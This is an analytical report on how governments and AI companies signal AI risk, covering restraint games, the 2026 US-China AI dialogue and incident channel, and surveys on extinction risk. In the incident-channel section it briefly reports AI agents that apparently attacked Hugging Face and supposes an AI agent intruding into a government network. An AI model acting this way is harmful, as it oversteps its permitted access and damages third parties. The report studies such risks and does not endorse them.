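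The missile gap of 1957 to 1961 shows how false claims can feed an arms race. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev said his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", which he later admitted was a bluff. The US Air Force estimated that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of intercontinental missiles as early as 1959. When the United States learned the truth in 1961, the Soviet Union had 4 and the United States had 40. The Air Force had a motive to overestimate the threat because it stood to receive more missiles, but its officers may have believed their estimate. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that the Soviet Union might have prevented a dangerous race by credibly sharing its real numbers. Yet the false estimate cannot explain the whole build-up, because the United States built most of the more than 1,000 missiles it had added by 1965 after discovering the error.

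Two other cases fit the model better. The Soviet launch of Sputnik in October 1957 revealed that the Soviet Union was slightly ahead, and the United States hurried to launch its own satellite within four months. South Africa, by contrast, assembled its first nuclear weapon in secret in 1979 and had five more by 1990 without setting off a race with its rivals. But Emery-Xu and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate their model and did not test it on a full set of technology races.

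The states in the model never lie, because true information either reaches them or does not, but one result is relevant to what governments say about danger. A state that minds disaster less will choose less safety, and its rival will respond by cutting its own. So if a government dismisses the danger of AI and a rival believes it is sincere, the rival has reason to be less careful too, even if the first government is privately worried and intends to be cautious.

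### Promising not to use an advantage

A country with a large lead in AI has to worry about how others expect it to use that lead. *Demonstrating Restraint* describes the fear that powerful AI would let the United States get its way in any dispute and keep that position indefinitely. The paper expresses doubt that such an advantage is technically possible, but a rival that believed it was might risk nuclear war to stop the United States from gaining it.

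In the game, the United States first learns whether it is restrained or aggressive, which the rival cannot see, and sends a signal of restraint. The rival then decides whether to attack. If the rival does not attack, the United States gains its advantage and decides whether to use it against the rival.

Suppose each side would lose 40 in an early war. Dominance would be worth 100 to an aggressive United States and nothing to a restrained one, and the rival would lose 200. If the United States promises restraint, it suffers a penalty only for breaking that promise.

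An aggressive United States will always make the promise. If it stayed silent, the rival would attack and the United States would lose 40. If it promises, its payoff is at least zero, because it can keep its word. The rival therefore learns nothing about American intentions from the promise. But if the penalty for breaking the promise is at least 100, even an aggressive United States gains nothing by breaking it, so the rival is safe without knowing those intentions.

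Spending money upfront works less well as a signal. A restrained United States would pay up to 40 to avoid a war, while an aggressive one would pay up to 140 because it would also gain dominance. An aggressive state can therefore match anything a restrained one would spend, then wait until it is strong enough to attack. Costs that a state must pay later, whatever it does, have the same problem.

Penalties for breaking a promise are harder to arrange than the example suggests, because of what *Demonstrating Restraint* calls the power-shift problem. A penalty has to deter the United States even after AI has made it far stronger and perhaps far richer. By then, a deposit that looks enormous today may be trivial, and other countries may have lost the power to punish the United States for breaking its promise. American voters may not want to punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary.

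The paper's "type-shift problem" is that a restrained country may become aggressive, because it elects a new government or because power changes what its leaders want. Suppose a rival is sure that the present government is sincere but thinks there is a chance *p* that a later one will use the advantage against the rival. The rival expects to lose 200 × *p* by waiting and 40 by attacking, so it waits only if *p* is at most 20%. A penalty large enough to deter any aggressive government would deter a later one too. The problem is most serious when the promise depends on the character of today's leaders, or when later leaders might want dominance more than anyone expected.

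Uncertainty makes restraint easier to signal. The 20% limit applies to a rival that is sure the United States will gain a decisive advantage. Suppose instead that the rival thinks there is a 50% chance that such an advantage is possible and, if it is, a 50% chance that the United States would get it first. The chance of a dominant United States is then 25%, so an attack would be worthwhile only if the rival thought that a dominant United States was more than 80% likely to abuse its position. Modest reassurance may keep its estimate below that level. Modest reassurance may also be enough if the rival expects to catch up later, because a promise of restraint would then have to hold for only a few years.

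A government that exaggerates its AI capabilities by claiming an unbeatable lead removes some of this helpful doubt and makes its promises of restraint harder to believe.

*Demonstrating Restraint* proposes combining several weak measures. The United States could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules that govern its AI models' behaviour, and give Congress more control over first strikes. More speculatively, it could keep many AI chips in a country that could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its promises, while Americans continued to use them remotely. Some signals could backfire. For example, new limits on weapons designed by AI might reassure a rival, or might convince it that such weapons are close.

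### Signals that governments misread

Governments also send signals unintentionally. *Decoding Intentions*, the CSET brief that applied the four kinds of signalling cost to AI, examines this problem in a case study of American statements about "democratic AI". These statements commit the United States to building human rights and privacy into the technology. They show what the country values, but they can also cause a rift with partners who do not share those values and expose the United States to charges of hypocrisy. These risks make the statements more credible to some listeners, although the officials who wrote them may not have intended to take any.

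Companies complicate signalling between governments because a foreign government may mistake their actions for the state's. *Demonstrating Restraint* cites research on Chinese reactions to AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that surpassed human players at the board game Go. Chinese military researchers treated the company's abilities as an extension of American power. A product launch meant to impress customers can therefore look like a display of national strength.

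CSET notes that messages from governments and companies are more credible when they agree. But in September 2026, the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI called for slower development while the US president told the public that there was nothing to fear. An official in Beijing could not have told from these public statements alone whether the Americans disagreed among themselves, the companies were trying to slow China down, or the president was hiding his government's real assessment.

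CSET suggests that officials consider whether, how and through which channel to reveal a capability, and that they rehearse crises with competitors as well as allies. The brief's historical model is the direct line between Washington and Moscow that followed the Cuban Missile Crisis.

### "Hoax" and "Super Intelligence"

On 14 September 2026, President Trump called himself "the Hoax Buster" and said the hoax was the idea that AI would destroy the world, according to RTL Today's *Truth Social posts* (2026). According to the Associated Press's summary of his view in the Los Angeles Times, the hoax was designed to help China. The posts quoted in Hindustan Times' *‘Will be bigger than internet’* are less direct. In one, Trump said that people who warn about AI would turn out to be working for others who do not have America's interests at heart. In another, he said that China had made clear it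 would "not stand in the way" of AI. Together, the posts suggest that slowing down would help China, but in the quoted passages Trump does not say that China invented the warnings.

His allies soon gave the word "hoax" a narrower meaning. Truthout's *Describing Himself as a “Hoax Buster,” Trump Dismisses Legitimate AI Concerns* quotes Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, telling reporters that the president meant "you're not all going to be dead in 10 years". Someone could accept Johnson's version and still think the risk of catastrophe was well worth reducing. A foreign government would therefore have learned little from the word about how seriously Washington took the danger.

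Trump's account of the Chinese position was also incomplete. NDTV Profit's *Trump’s AI Message* reported that Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, had warned at the weekend that AI threatened national security. His warning is consistent with what Trump said about Xi Jinping, since a government can fear a technology and still refuse to restrict its development. Chen may have been thinking of spies, hackers or unrest, so the warning does not show that Chinese leaders fear losing control of AI.

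Within two weeks, the two governments had agreed to discuss the subject. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), a report from the state news agency Xinhua, described "candid, in-depth and constructive" exchanges during trade talks on or before 21 September. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that, after Trump and Xi met, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November. The American account of the agreement also included a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to *US, China agree on AI incident channel* (2026).

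China's statement of 26 September instead used the name "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to another Express Tribune story, *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*. According to the American account, both sides had agreed to the term "super intelligence". Axios and Reuters reported that Beijing said it valued Washington's use of the term. Two days later, China called the talks an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026).

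The difference in names may matter less than it seems. American officials now use "super intelligence" as a name for AI in general, and VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* explains "SI" as what people commonly call AI. So the American and Chinese names do not show whether the two governments discussed machines that surpass humans. But without common terms, each government can more easily describe the same talks at home in the way that suits it.

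The table separates what officials said or did from explanations of why. Each explanation is an inference, and more than one may be true.

| What officials said or did | If it reflects their beliefs | If it is strategic |
|---|---|---|
| Trump called fears of an AI takeover a hoax | He thinks the danger is negligible | He wants to protect investment and growth, or to show rivals that America will not slow down |
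| Trump said China would not stand in AI's way | He understood this to be Xi's position | It weakens the case for American restraint |
| Chen warned that AI threatens national security | Chinese officials see a serious danger | It justifies tighter control at home |
| The governments gave the dialogue different names | They see its subject differently | Each wants a version that suits its own public |

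Trump's decision to start a dialogue about AI risks is slightly better evidence of what he believes than his posts are, because it took officials' time and exposed him to criticism from supporters who had taken the word "hoax" literally. But a government that thought an AI takeover impossible would still have reason to talk to China about hacking or military accidents.

### What followed in November

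In a speech reported on 11 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described what the United States expected from the dialogue. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reported that the two countries would warn each other promptly about serious incidents and exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* gave a similar account and added that Bessent wanted neither side to have illusions about their differences over AI. He expected the talks to advance when Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen later that month.

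After that meeting, Bessent told CNBC the two leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA found no such agreement in any written statement released after the talks. Bessent may still be right, since leaders often agree on things in conversation, but an unwritten promise is easier to break. Nobody outside the room knows whether this one covers every weapon or only the largest decisions, so either leader could interpret it loosely with little damage to their reputation.

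Trump's language in Shenzhen was milder than in September. He still opposed any "globalist regulation" of superintelligence and called the technology "almost completely good", but he said it had some bad elements and that "we have to be careful". He may have changed his mind, or he may have adjusted his words for an audience that included the leader with whom he had just discussed the risks. He also called the United States the world leader in superintelligence, a claim that can either discourage a rival from competing or push it to move faster.

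The incident channel could carry more reliable information than speeches. Suppose Chinese officials find an American AI agent inside a government network and think there is a 20% chance that the intrusion is deliberate. If Washington then says it was an accident, their estimate should stay at 20%, because Washington would say the same about a deliberate intrusion.

A warning that arrives before the victim discovers the intrusion is evidence of an accident, because an attacker would not want to give the victim time to defend itself. Suppose the chance that an intrusion is deliberate starts at 20%, and the United States would give early warning of 80% of accidents but only 10% of attacks. After an early warning, the chance that the intrusion is deliberate falls to 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.64), or about 3%. If no warning comes, it rises to 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.16), or about 53%, so silence is more alarming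 than it was before the channel was set up.

Treating silence as a sign of an attack is dangerous if a government is silent because it does not know what has happened. OpenAI, for example, took about a week to find that its own agents had probably attacked Hugging Face. If Washington could give early warning of only 30% of accidents, and Chinese officials knew how often American companies fail to notice or report an incident, silence would raise their estimate of the chance of an attack from 20% to just 24%. If they instead assumed that Washington learned of 80% of accidents in time, they would treat an innocent silence as probable evidence of an attack.

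## Do AI companies overstate or understate the risk? The evidence

Governments rely on AI companies for much of what they know about dangerous AI. Some critics say the companies exaggerate the danger because fear is good for business, while others say company leaders are more frightened than they admit in public. Surveys, old records, a share prospectus and dated predictions provide some evidence on who is right.

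### What the critics say

Critics who accuse AI companies of hype argue that warnings about danger help sell their products. In Alexander's summary of the argument, customers will assume that a system clever enough to kill everyone is clever enough to help run their business. The investor Michael Burry called the warnings "hype and puffery" (Goble, 2026, *AI Guardrails Aren't Just About Safety. They're About Who Gets to Decide*). Harrison Rolfes, a PitchBook analyst, told the Associated Press in September 2026 that calls for caution seemed meant to win over investors before the companies sold shares.

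Others allege regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. The conservative broadcaster Erick Erickson, in *The Resurgent Doomers*, argues that Anthropic wants the US government to halt its competitors' progress before Meta's freely available models catch up. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile opinion column, claims that the outside auditors Amodei favours would come from organisations with financial or personal ties to Anthropic. Conrad Stosz, who used to lead the government's AI testing centre, told the Associated Press that the companies were promising to set their own audit terms and choose their own evaluators instead of asking for more oversight from the centre.

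Some critics say that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms that are already happening. Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the same reporter that the debate had returned to existential risk while neglecting present dangers, such as military AI systems that already help to kill people. ABC News' version of the story, *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), described the talk as turning towards "unproven threats". The Los Angeles Times version used "potential threats", which is more favourable to the companies.

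Jacob Coxon made the opposite charge when he left Anthropic that month. In a post reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), he wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that "this is not a marketing stunt". He said many executives and senior researchers choose milder words for the press "to sound sensible". Mowshowitz adds in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* that the companies discourage current staff from discussing extinction, which would be odd if they were trying to spread fear.

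The companies deny that their warnings are new or empty. An Anthropic spokesperson told the Associated Press that Anthropic had called for regulation for several years, and an OpenAI spokesperson pointed to the company's training pause. Company leaders also disagree. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, told President Trump that there had been too much alarmism about AI.

Overstatement and understatement should leave different traces:

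| Comparison | If companies overstate the danger | If companies understate it |
|---|---|---|
| People with and without a stake | Company leaders sound more alarmed than outsiders | Company leaders sound less alarmed |
| The same person over time | Alarm starts or grows once there is a company to promote | Alarm fades |
| Private and public statements | Leaders are calmer in private | Leaders are more worried in private |
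| Different audiences | Warnings are strongest where they win sales or helpful rules | Warnings are weakest where they would cost money |
| Predictions and outcomes | Dangerous abilities arrive later than predicted | Dangerous abilities arrive sooner |

### People with and without a stake

The largest body of evidence from people outside the companies comes from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. It ran its latest survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026, in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. According to Portfolio's Hungarian report on the survey, *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading AI conferences and journals in 2023. It received 2,052 replies (about 10%) and kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited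 by mistake.

The survey asked for the chance that future AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer to the general version of the question was 10%, and the average was 18%. Across all three versions, 51% of the 1,489 respondents gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

Company leaders give similar figures. Evan Hubinger's estimate of a more than 10% chance that AI kills everyone within a decade is close to the survey median, although the survey's general question set no deadline. Amodei's 25% is higher, but according to Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* it covers any way things could go "really, really badly", including severe misuse and destabilised societies. A quarter of the researchers surveyed gave at least 25% for a narrower set of outcomes.

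This comparison would mislead if worried researchers were much more likely to reply. Suppose those who put the risk at 10% or more were twice as likely to answer as everyone else. Their share of the whole profession would then be

(51 / 2) / (51 / 2 + 49) ≈ 34%

instead of 51%. If they were three times as likely to answer, it would be 26%. Even a strong bias of this kind would leave a large minority who share the companies' stated concern.

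AI Impacts' *FAQ* gives reasons to think that the bias was small in the 2023 survey. The invitation described the subject as "the future of AI progress" without mentioning risk, and respondents were offered payment. About 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, so few people quit in protest at questions about extinction. People who had thought little or not at all about the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median risk as everyone else, 5%. But the response rate was 15%, which left more room for bias than in the earlier survey.

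Company publicity may have raised researchers' more recent estimates of the risk. Their median estimate doubled from 5% in 2023 to 10% in 2024, while company leaders were issuing prominent warnings. But Anthropic's publicity cannot explain the answers to the 2016 survey, because the company was not founded until 2021. That survey found the same median chance of an extremely bad outcome as the 2023 one.

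Other surveys show that results depend heavily on the question. In a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers that Portfolio describes, only 3% named existential risk as their main concern in response to an open-ended question. This appears to be a survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, which AI Impacts says had a 4% response rate. The two results are compatible, because a person can put the chance of extinction at 10% and still worry more about something more likely.

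A panel of 272 experts estimated that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each had a more than 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*. The organisers counted losses above $100 billion as a catastrophe, so these estimates provide little evidence about the risk of extinction. In a Cybernews poll of 103 researchers in October 2026, 30% found it very plausible that self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and 8% found it not at all plausible (Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*). *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the experts least familiar with AI safety were the least concerned. Learning about AI safety may make people more concerned, or concerned people may be more likely to study it.

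These surveys do not show how worried the staff of the leading companies are. AI Impacts thinks its sample under-represents them, because their employers publish less than they used to. In its 2023 survey, the median was at least 5% among both industry and university respondents, but "industry" includes many firms that do not build the most advanced models. Palisade Research, a non-profit that warns about AI, interviewed current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that one interviewee, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at 10% or more, and another, Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put it at about half. Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts and says they are not a representative sample.

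Company leaders do not sound more alarmed than outside researchers about the size of the risk, but the two groups differ on how fast AI will progress. Portfolio reports that the median expert in the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a series of forecasting surveys, expected much less progress than the heads of the leading laboratories did. A company that wanted to impress investors would have more to gain from overstating its rate of progress than from overstating the chance of extinction.

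### Before there was a company to promote

At least one AI executive discussed the danger before he had any AI to sell, which is evidence against the claim that executives invented it as marketing. Alexander points to a 62-page record of a discussion on 27 October 2013 about how to deal with the risk from superintelligence. Those taking part included Amodei and the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. At the time, Amodei did not work in the technology industry, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed.

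By July 2017 he worked at OpenAI. He told the *80,000 Hours* podcast that he worked mainly on safety, in a team that so far was just him and Paul Christiano. He feared an arms race in which companies neglected safety to be first, and hoped they could be made to cooperate. So the idea behind his September 2026 call for companies to slow down together is one he has held for years. An AI company was paying him in 2017, but he was not yet running one or preparing to sell its shares.

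These records are strong evidence against invention but say nothing about emphasis. Suppose a listener considers three explanations of a leader's warnings equally likely. The leader may have made up the fear for business reasons, may hold it and always state it plainly, or may hold it and stress it when that pays. Suppose also that 5% of leaders who made up the fear would have left an early record of it, compared with 60% of those who hold it. Finding such a record reduces the chance of invention from 33% to

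0.05 / (0.05 + 0.60 + 0.60) = 4%

and raises each of the other two explanations to 48%. Ten more records from 2013 would still leave those two equally likely.

Early concern is also a poor guide to later conduct. Elon Musk warned about AI in 2014, but his company xAI was silent about extreme risks in 2025. He may still have been worried at that point.

The evidence also suffers from selection bias, because people look up the early statements of leaders who are already famous for warning. A fair test would compare what every head of a large AI company said before joining the industry with what they say now. If most of them became less alarmed as their companies grew, the records would support the charge of understatement, even counting Amodei, who has been consistent.

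### Private and public statements

People often speak more freely to colleagues than to the press, so internal documents can show whether a public warning is sincere. Alexander quotes a 2026 *New Yorker* article on a dispute inside OpenAI. In 2017 Amodei hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, as OpenAI's policy and ethics adviser. Hedley gave executives a presentation on how to avoid a "catastrophic" arms race, perhaps through a coalition of AI labs that would eventually work with an international body similar to NATO.

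As Hedley remembered it, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, did not see how this would help the company beat its competitors, and kept asking how to raise more money and win. Alexander adds that Amodei constantly told his colleagues that their work was too dangerous to release. Such warnings could not have attracted customers, and they seem to have lost him support inside the company.

The presentation is a better source than the conversation, because Hedley described the conversation years later and had been on one side of the argument. Private statements can also be strategic, since an executive in a power struggle may exaggerate a danger to stop a rival's project. Still, the account is much more consistent with Amodei being worried than with him feigning worry for the public. It reflects less well on OpenAI, where, if Hedley is right, one of the most powerful people treated the same danger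 mainly as a business question.

Coxon, who had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, claims that executives sound more frightened in private than in public. He did not name the executives in his post, so nobody can compare what each one said in private and in public. Someone frightened enough to resign may also remember his colleagues' fears better than their reassurances.

Mowshowitz says the companies keep employees quiet mostly through cultural pressure, but that some staff, especially at Anthropic, lack permission to speak. The Palisade interviews fit this, since the only participant from Anthropic had already left. But Hubinger replied publicly to Coxon while still working at Anthropic. According to The State of AI, he wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence, that is,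 to make such systems do what people intend.

Companies have ordinary reasons to restrict what employees say. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares, and US securities law limits how a company may promote itself during that process. Employees' silence is therefore weak evidence that leaders are hiding how frightened they are, though it does count against the claim that companies are campaigning to spread fear.

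Lawsuits can force companies to release emails and internal estimates, which would reveal more than either man's account. An email in which an executive told colleagues that extinction was a useful story for investors would strongly support the charge of hype. If a company told the public 10% while its internal estimate was 40%, that would be equally strong evidence that it understated the risk. Readers would still need to see the surrounding messages, because lawyers quote the passages that help their clients.

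### Essays, proposed laws and the prospectus

Within a few months, Amodei warned the public, legislators and investors about the danger of AI, so the warnings can be compared. In September 2026, according to Boston 25 News, he said that within a year, and perhaps within six months, AI might be able to direct a swarm of agents powerful enough to seize the whole internet. In its prospectus the following month, his company listed possible harms without dates. It wrote that AI systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention", and that a serious incident could harm its business even if another company's model caused it.

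Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic wrote its prospectus to sound as much like a normal company as possible while still claiming a grand mission. If the company talked about danger mainly to impress investors, its warnings should have been most vivid there. But the prospectus also gives some support to the charge of hype. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*, it suggests that Anthropic is the company best placed to handle the danger. A warning followed by that claim can promote the company even if both are sincere.

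When a company's officers and directors must sign a document, the company has a legal reason to mention even dangers it thinks remote. Listing a danger protects it against a later claim that it hid the danger from shareholders, and the legal penalty falls mainly on omissions and false reassurance. The State of AI argues that Anthropic could discuss existential risk with little consequence until it had to describe the risk in such a document, but signing does not add a serious consequence for giving the warning.

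Investors could learn more from what a company spends on safety than from the length of its warnings. Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* reports that an earlier draft of the prospectus called safety work "resource-intensive" but gave no figure. Anthropic said separately that it used about 6% of its AI research computing power for safety work during a sample week in July. That share seems small for a company that fears a catastrophe, although some safety research needs skilled people more than computing power.

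The timing of the September warnings is also weak evidence about their motive. Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had submitted a draft registration for a share sale, so it already had investors in mind when Amodei called for a slowdown in his essay. But the Hugging Face attack in July and Coxon's resignation also came before the essay, and either could have prompted it.

The charge of regulatory capture is easier to test, because anyone can read the rules a company proposes and work out who would pay for them. Amodei published a second essay on 30 November with five principles for legislation. According to Hot Air, which summarises several of them, developers would have to assess risks before training a new frontier model or using it internally, and government agencies or outside organisations they license would test it. The government could block training and internal use as well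 as public release. These proposals partly answer Stosz's September complaint, because they give government agencies a role, but they also let private organisations do the testing.

If these rules cost $100 million for each frontier model, the cost would be 0.6% of the $16.3 billion in revenue that Anthropic reported for the first half of 2026. A start-up with $100 million in revenue would have to spend all of it. If the rules applied only to the most capable models, most start-ups would pay nothing until they tried to build one. Anthropic's largest rivals could easily afford the cost, so the rules would do little to protect Anthropic from OpenAI or Google, but they could protect all three from a newcomer.

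One proposal would also restrict Anthropic. Amodei wants a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that recursive self-improvement is Anthropic's core business plan and that the company expects to lose to its rivals without it. A company that only wanted to burden others would be unlikely to propose this limit. But Anthropic also says it will not slow down alone, and a limit that binds everyone could preserve the lead of whichever company is ahead when it takes effect.

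In October Anthropic had also supported letting governments ask a court to block a dangerous model, while opposing a requirement to build kill switches. These positions suggest that Anthropic wants some restrictions and has a say in which ones are adopted. The charge of regulatory capture would be stronger if Anthropic regularly supported rules that hurt small developers and opposed those that hurt itself, but its reported proposals do not consistently follow this pattern.

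### Whether extinction crowds out present harms

Shoker's charge could be true even if no one is lying, because a sincere warning about extinction can take up time that a legislator would otherwise have given to surveillance or military AI. The charge depends on whether attention to one danger reduces attention to the others.

AI researchers seem able to worry about both extinction and harms such as misinformation. In the AI Impacts survey, as reported by Portfolio, 83% said that AI making false information easier to spread deserved substantial or extreme concern. 77% said the same of large-scale manipulation of public opinion, and 46% of a powerful AI system with badly chosen goals. So although the researchers gave extinction a median chance of 10%, they did not treat it as the only danger, or even the most pressing one.

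Public attention also grew after the September warnings. The pollster David Shor, whom Mowshowitz quotes, found that AI's importance to American voters rose as much in one week as in the whole previous year. He also found that 80% thought AI was likely to cause widespread job losses within ten years, and 64% thought it could threaten humanity's survival. If total attention is growing, extinction can get more of it without other subjects getting less.

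None of this shows that the harms Shoker named got more attention. Job losses and extinction could have gained attention while military AI was neglected. Counting news stories and legislative hearings on each subject before and after September would test her charge directly. If hearings on surveillance and military use fell while those on extinction rose, she would have a strong case, whatever the company leaders intended.

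### Anthropic's forecast for early 2027

Dated predictions can be publicly proven wrong, unlike most claims about extinction. In March 2025 Anthropic told the White House science office that it expected "powerful AI" to emerge in late 2026 or early 2027. It defined this as AI that matches or exceeds Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, and often calls it a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Amodei's fuller description adds that such systems could work alone for days or weeks and that millions of copies could run at once.

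Redwood Research examined the forecast in autumn 2025 and gave it about a 6% chance of coming true. It proposed counting the forecast as wrong if, at the start of July 2027, AI systems clearly cannot automate almost all AI research, almost all scientific research that people can do remotely, or most white-collar jobs that people can do remotely.

The analysis also worked backwards from March 2027 to estimate the milestones that should come before it if progress was reasonably smooth. Anthropic did not set these milestones.

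| Date | Engineering tasks that AI systems should usually complete inside an AI company | Expected speed-up of research engineers |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Those that take a person a day | 1.8 times |
| June 2026 | Those that take a person two weeks | Almost 3 times |
| September 2026 | Those that take a person many months | About 5 times |
| December 2026 | Almost all research engineering | Much faster than people |

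The first milestone seems to have been met. METR reported in May 2026 that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview succeeded about half the time on tasks that take a person at least 16 hours. Redwood Research halves METR's figures to allow for the difficulty of real work inside companies, which gives at least eight hours, or a working day. In 2025, Redwood argued against the forecast using a trend that predicted 16 hours only by the end of 2026, so progress was faster than its argument assumed.

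Later evidence looks less favourable to Anthropic. In September 2026, when AI systems were forecast to be completing tasks that take many months, OpenAI claimed only to have a research assistant that worked under human direction on well-defined tasks lasting a few days. Anthropic said that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research work in August, up from less than 1% in February. That is a rapid rise, but far from the full automation that Redwood Research's timeline put in February 2027. The forecast now looks unlikely to come true on time, though less unlikely than it did in 2025.

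An earlier prediction by Amodei missed its date. He said that AI would be writing 90% of code between June and September 2025, and that it might be writing essentially all of it by about March 2026. Redwood Research concluded that the 90% prediction had not come true, with some complications. In June 2026 Anthropic put Claude's share of its own merged code in May at over 80%. AI's share of code had risen as Amodei predicted, but more slowly, even at a company that uses its own product heavily. Redwood Research also warns that this share is a poor measure of progress, because Anthropic's staff reported working only 20% to 40% faster when AI already wrote much of their code.

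These misses give the overstatement charge its best support, but they concern speed and do not show that anyone was insincere. Anthropic sometimes wrote that it "expects" powerful AI by the date and at other times only that it "could" arrive, so Redwood Research assumed that the company meant a probability of about 50%. Suppose an observer thinks it equally likely that 50% was a sound estimate and that the true chance was 6%. If the forecast fails, the chance that the estimate was far too high rises only to

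(0.5 × 0.94) / (0.5 × 0.94 + 0.5 × 0.50) ≈ 65%

An estimate that was far too high could still be an honest mistake. People who work with a technology every day and hope it succeeds may expect it too soon. The programmers who thought AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down made a similar mistake.

Anthropic's spending fits a real belief in rapid growth. The company has agreed to pay around $450 billion for cloud computing over the next seven to ten years, according to reporting that Mowshowitz quotes. But such long contracts would make sense whether powerful AI arrived in 2027 or in 2032. The company's internal hiring and product plans would be more informative if compared with its public forecast of when powerful AI will arrive. If the company were planning for human engineers to still do most of the work in 2028, that forecast would look like advertising.

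Researchers' later dates do not prove that AI companies exaggerate. In the 2024 AI Impacts survey, the median respondent gave an even chance of machines outperforming people at every task by 2042, five years earlier than in the 2023 survey. That definition is harder to meet than Anthropic's because it includes physical work and requires the machines to be cheaper than people. When the question was about automating every occupation, the date was 2098.

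### Alexander's case against a corporate plot

Alexander argued in October 2026 that the hype, capture and distraction stories are all "clearly false". His reasons were that experts outside the companies are just as concerned, that company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that such a plot would be very stupid.

To support the first point, he cites the AI Impacts survey and prominent individuals. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared a Turing Award with Yann LeCun for their work on deep learning, began warning the public in 2023. LeCun, who runs an AI company worth $3 billion, is not worried. Christiano, who left OpenAI in 2021, later gave even odds of "doom" shortly after AI reaches human level. Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* that in September 2026 Christiano saw a "meaningful risk"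 of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

Alexander overstates the independence of some of these people, since Hinton worked at Google until he quit to give his warnings. Famous names are also easy to cherry-pick. The survey is better evidence, but it reached too few people at the leading companies to support "just as concerned". It does support the weaker claim Alexander needs, that many people with no AI company to promote think extinction is a serious possibility.

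His second reason holds up well for Amodei. His third is plausible, because the warnings have had real drawbacks. The president called the danger a hoax, and Anthropic told investors that its position on safety could bring a political backlash. Mowshowitz quotes a poll in which nearly eight in ten Americans wanted to slow or stop AI development, which is a bad result if the industry was spreading fear to increase its sales. But companies sometimes adopt bad strategies, and a strategy with serious drawbacks can still do a company more good than harm. Nobody knows how many customers, recruits and investors Anthropic would have attracted without its reputation for taking the danger seriously.

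Some critics ask why anyone who believed the warnings would run an AI company. Nanda told Palisade that he would leave Google DeepMind if he did not think his work there reduced the risk. An executive who expects rivals to build the technology anyway can give a similar answer, and Tan's model of a race shows how such a person could keep going despite expecting a loss. According to SMARTmania, however, Irving thinks companies exaggerate their need to coordinate and could simply stop. If he is right, leaders may be honest about the danger but understate how much choice they have.

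The more careful critics do not claim that the fear is fake. Dossier's *AI Doomers Don’t Want to Stop AI. They Want to Control It* accuses Anthropic of using warnings of doom to promote its share sale and control the industry, yet grants that most people who warn about AI are sincere. Goble likewise notes that a real danger and a commercial advantage can coexist. Alexander's three reasons do not answer this version of the charge, because an executive who has believed in the danger since 2013 can still learn which audiences reward talking about it.

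Suppose an executive believes that AI has a 15% chance of causing extinction and is already enabling harmful surveillance. If he mentions only extinction to legislators drafting a surveillance bill, everything he says is sincere, but his choice of subject still serves the company. The omission becomes misreporting if he means them to conclude that he thinks surveillance is a minor problem. Records of which dangers executives raise with which officials, and which bills were pending at the time, would therefore be more useful than further proof that executives fear extinction.

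## Researchers and campaigners who adjust their message

Campaigners and independent researchers have no AI product to sell, but they need officials, journalists and donors to take them seriously. Some ask for much less than they want, for fear of seeming extreme. Others may make the danger sound closer or more certain than they think it is, because a distant and uncertain danger gets little attention.

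### Asking for less than one wants

Suppose a researcher thinks all work towards AGI should stop, but expects a minister to ignore anyone who says so. She asks instead for a rule that companies must report their safety tests. Everything she says is true, but she doesn't mention that she thinks the rule is far too weak.

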